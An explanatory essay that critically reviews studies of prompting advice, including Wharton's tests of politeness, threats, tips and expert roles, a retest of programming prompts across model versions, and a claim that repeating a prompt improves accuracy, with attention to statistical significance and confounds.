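Some widely shared prompting advice did not come from benchmark results. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have been testing such advice in a series called *Prompting Science*. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered each question 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature 0.

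A question counted as passed if the model got it right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51, depending on the threshold. The table shows how many percentage points the share of passed questions rose or fell with each change to the standard prompt.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o, all 100 right | GPT-4o, at least 51 right | GPT-4o-mini, all 100 right | GPT-4o-mini, at least 51 right |
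|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about the answer format | −8.6 | −1.5 | −12.1 | +1.5 |
| "Please answer the following question" | −7.1 | 0.0 | −14.6 | +3.0 |
| "I order you to answer the following question" | −7.1 | +2.0 | −13.1 | −1.0 |

All the changes in the "all 100 right" columns are significant, and none in the "at least 51 right" columns are. The new prompts made the models less consistent, but didn't significantly change how many questions they usually got right. A paper that reported only one of these standards could conclude that the prompt matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which standard it reported.

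Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting is consistently important. But *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), their summary of the report, lists the polite and commanding prompts with the format instruction included. If the summary is right, changing only the opening line lowered performance about as much as removing the format instruction, and the drop may have little to do with formatting.

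They also compared the models with a random-guessing rate of 25% for these four-option questions, and found that neither model did significantly better when it had to answer a question correctly all 100 times. That comparison is misleading because a guesser would meet this standard on 25% of the questions only if it repeated its first guess on each question all 100 times. If it guessed afresh each time, its chance of getting even one question right in all 100 attempts would be practically zero.

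Neither "Please" nor "I order you" consistently beat the other. By the majority standard, "Please" led by 6.6 points on GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.006), while "I order you" led by 4.0 points on GPT-4o (p = 0.065). The GPT-4o-mini result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons between these two prompts, but not after a correction for all 36 comparisons in the report. The 95% interval for the GPT-4o difference runs from 0 to 8.1 points, so politeness could still matter for a particular model.

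"Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate on one question by 61 points and lowered it on another by 63. With 100 attempts per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, and 17 of these 20 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 198 questions.

These swings roughly cancel out in the total, and nobody knows how to predict them. They may also have little to do with politeness. When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, any change to the text, perhaps even an extra space, can change which one it produces. The calculation also assumes that the 100 attempts are independent, which is doubtful at temperature 0 if a server handled many of them under similar conditions. Running the same prompt on two different days would show how much of the difference comes from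 the wording.

The third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), tested threats and tips. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found no meaningful effect from threats or tips on difficult academic benchmarks. As with politeness, accuracy on some individual questions changed a great deal. Search Engine Journal reports an improvement of up to 36%, but a user has no reliable way to tell which questions will benefit.

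For the fourth report, the team tested prompts that tell the model to act as an expert. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the evidence doesn't support the common belief that such roles improve results. Meincke suggests that roles matter less than people assumed when language models first came out. Penn Today reports that this held for most of the models, and that it contradicts advice from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to assign roles. Vaugrante and colleagues also found little effect, with an average change of 1% for ExpertPrompting. A role may still help set the tone or level of detail.

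### The same prompts on other models

A method can stop working because models change, even if the original result was correct. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig looked for this in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) by repeating part of an earlier study of prompts for Python programming. Both teams gave GPT-4o the same 195 tasks three times at a temperature of 0.2, so their results for this model should have been nearly the same.

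| Prompt | Original pass@1 | Retest pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Two examples of inputs and outputs | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Chain of thought | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The gain from examples fell from 3.9 points to 1.3, a difference of about five tasks, which is weak evidence that examples had become less useful. The larger change was in the scores themselves. All three fell, by an average of 6.5 points, which is five times the gain from examples in the retest. A researcher who had reused the original baseline score and run only the prompt with examples would have concluded that examples lower the score by 4.1 points.

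Rudyk and colleagues checked that leaving out tasks didn't cause the drop. The company may have changed the model without renaming it, or the two teams may have handled the replies differently. The retest, for example, limited replies to 1,024 tokens.

They also compared an older and a newer model from each of three families. They report relative changes, but their counts of solved tasks give these gains over the plain prompt in percentage points:

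| Model | Two examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with right and wrong examples | Reasoning written as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral-Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |

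(The counts give GPT-4o a score of 41.5% with chain of thought. The 41.0% that Rudyk and colleagues print matches its score for reasoning written as code.)

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting methods change differently between older and newer models in each family, with newer GPT models benefiting less and Qwen models still benefiting substantially from examples. The gains are too small to support such detailed conclusions. With 195 tasks, the rule of thumb puts the threshold for a significant lead at about 7 points, and the largest gain in the table is 5.0. The threshold may be somewhat lower for two prompts on the same model, but Qwen2.5's gain of 0.9 points from examples amounts to fewer than two tasks per run. The two Mistral models also differ greatly in size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of model age.

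The two columns with solved examples look alike, and each shows a gain on five of the six models. Chain of thought without examples helped only Mistral-7B. If the gains are real, they probably come from the examples, which give the model more information about what the function should return. A clearer description of the task might have worked just as well.

Retests are hard to compare because they seldom share a set-up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, which covers methods that call a model several times, found that earlier papers used many different benchmarks and models. Most of the retests above also used models from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show how the same prompts affect current models.

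There is one sign that *prompt repetition*, which sends the whole prompt twice in one message, still helps on newer models. In *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, the software company Orq.ai reports that accuracy rose by more than it had expected in its retest on 13 models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Prompt repetition is almost the same idea as Re-Reading, and it could plausibly work because a language model processes text from left to right. When the model processes the start of a question, it can't yet take the end into account, but it can when it processes the second copy. The gains on Llama 3 in the retest by Vaugrante and colleagues would fit this explanation.

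Orq.ai's test covered 13 models, six benchmarks and 334 runs. If the company tried both prompts on every combination of model and benchmark, it ran each prompt about twice per combination. That is few for a small benchmark, and the 13 models don't provide 13 independent tests because they answered the same questions. The original claim also covered only models that don't reason before they answer. A reasoning model may restate the question in its working, in which case repeating the question in the prompt would help less.
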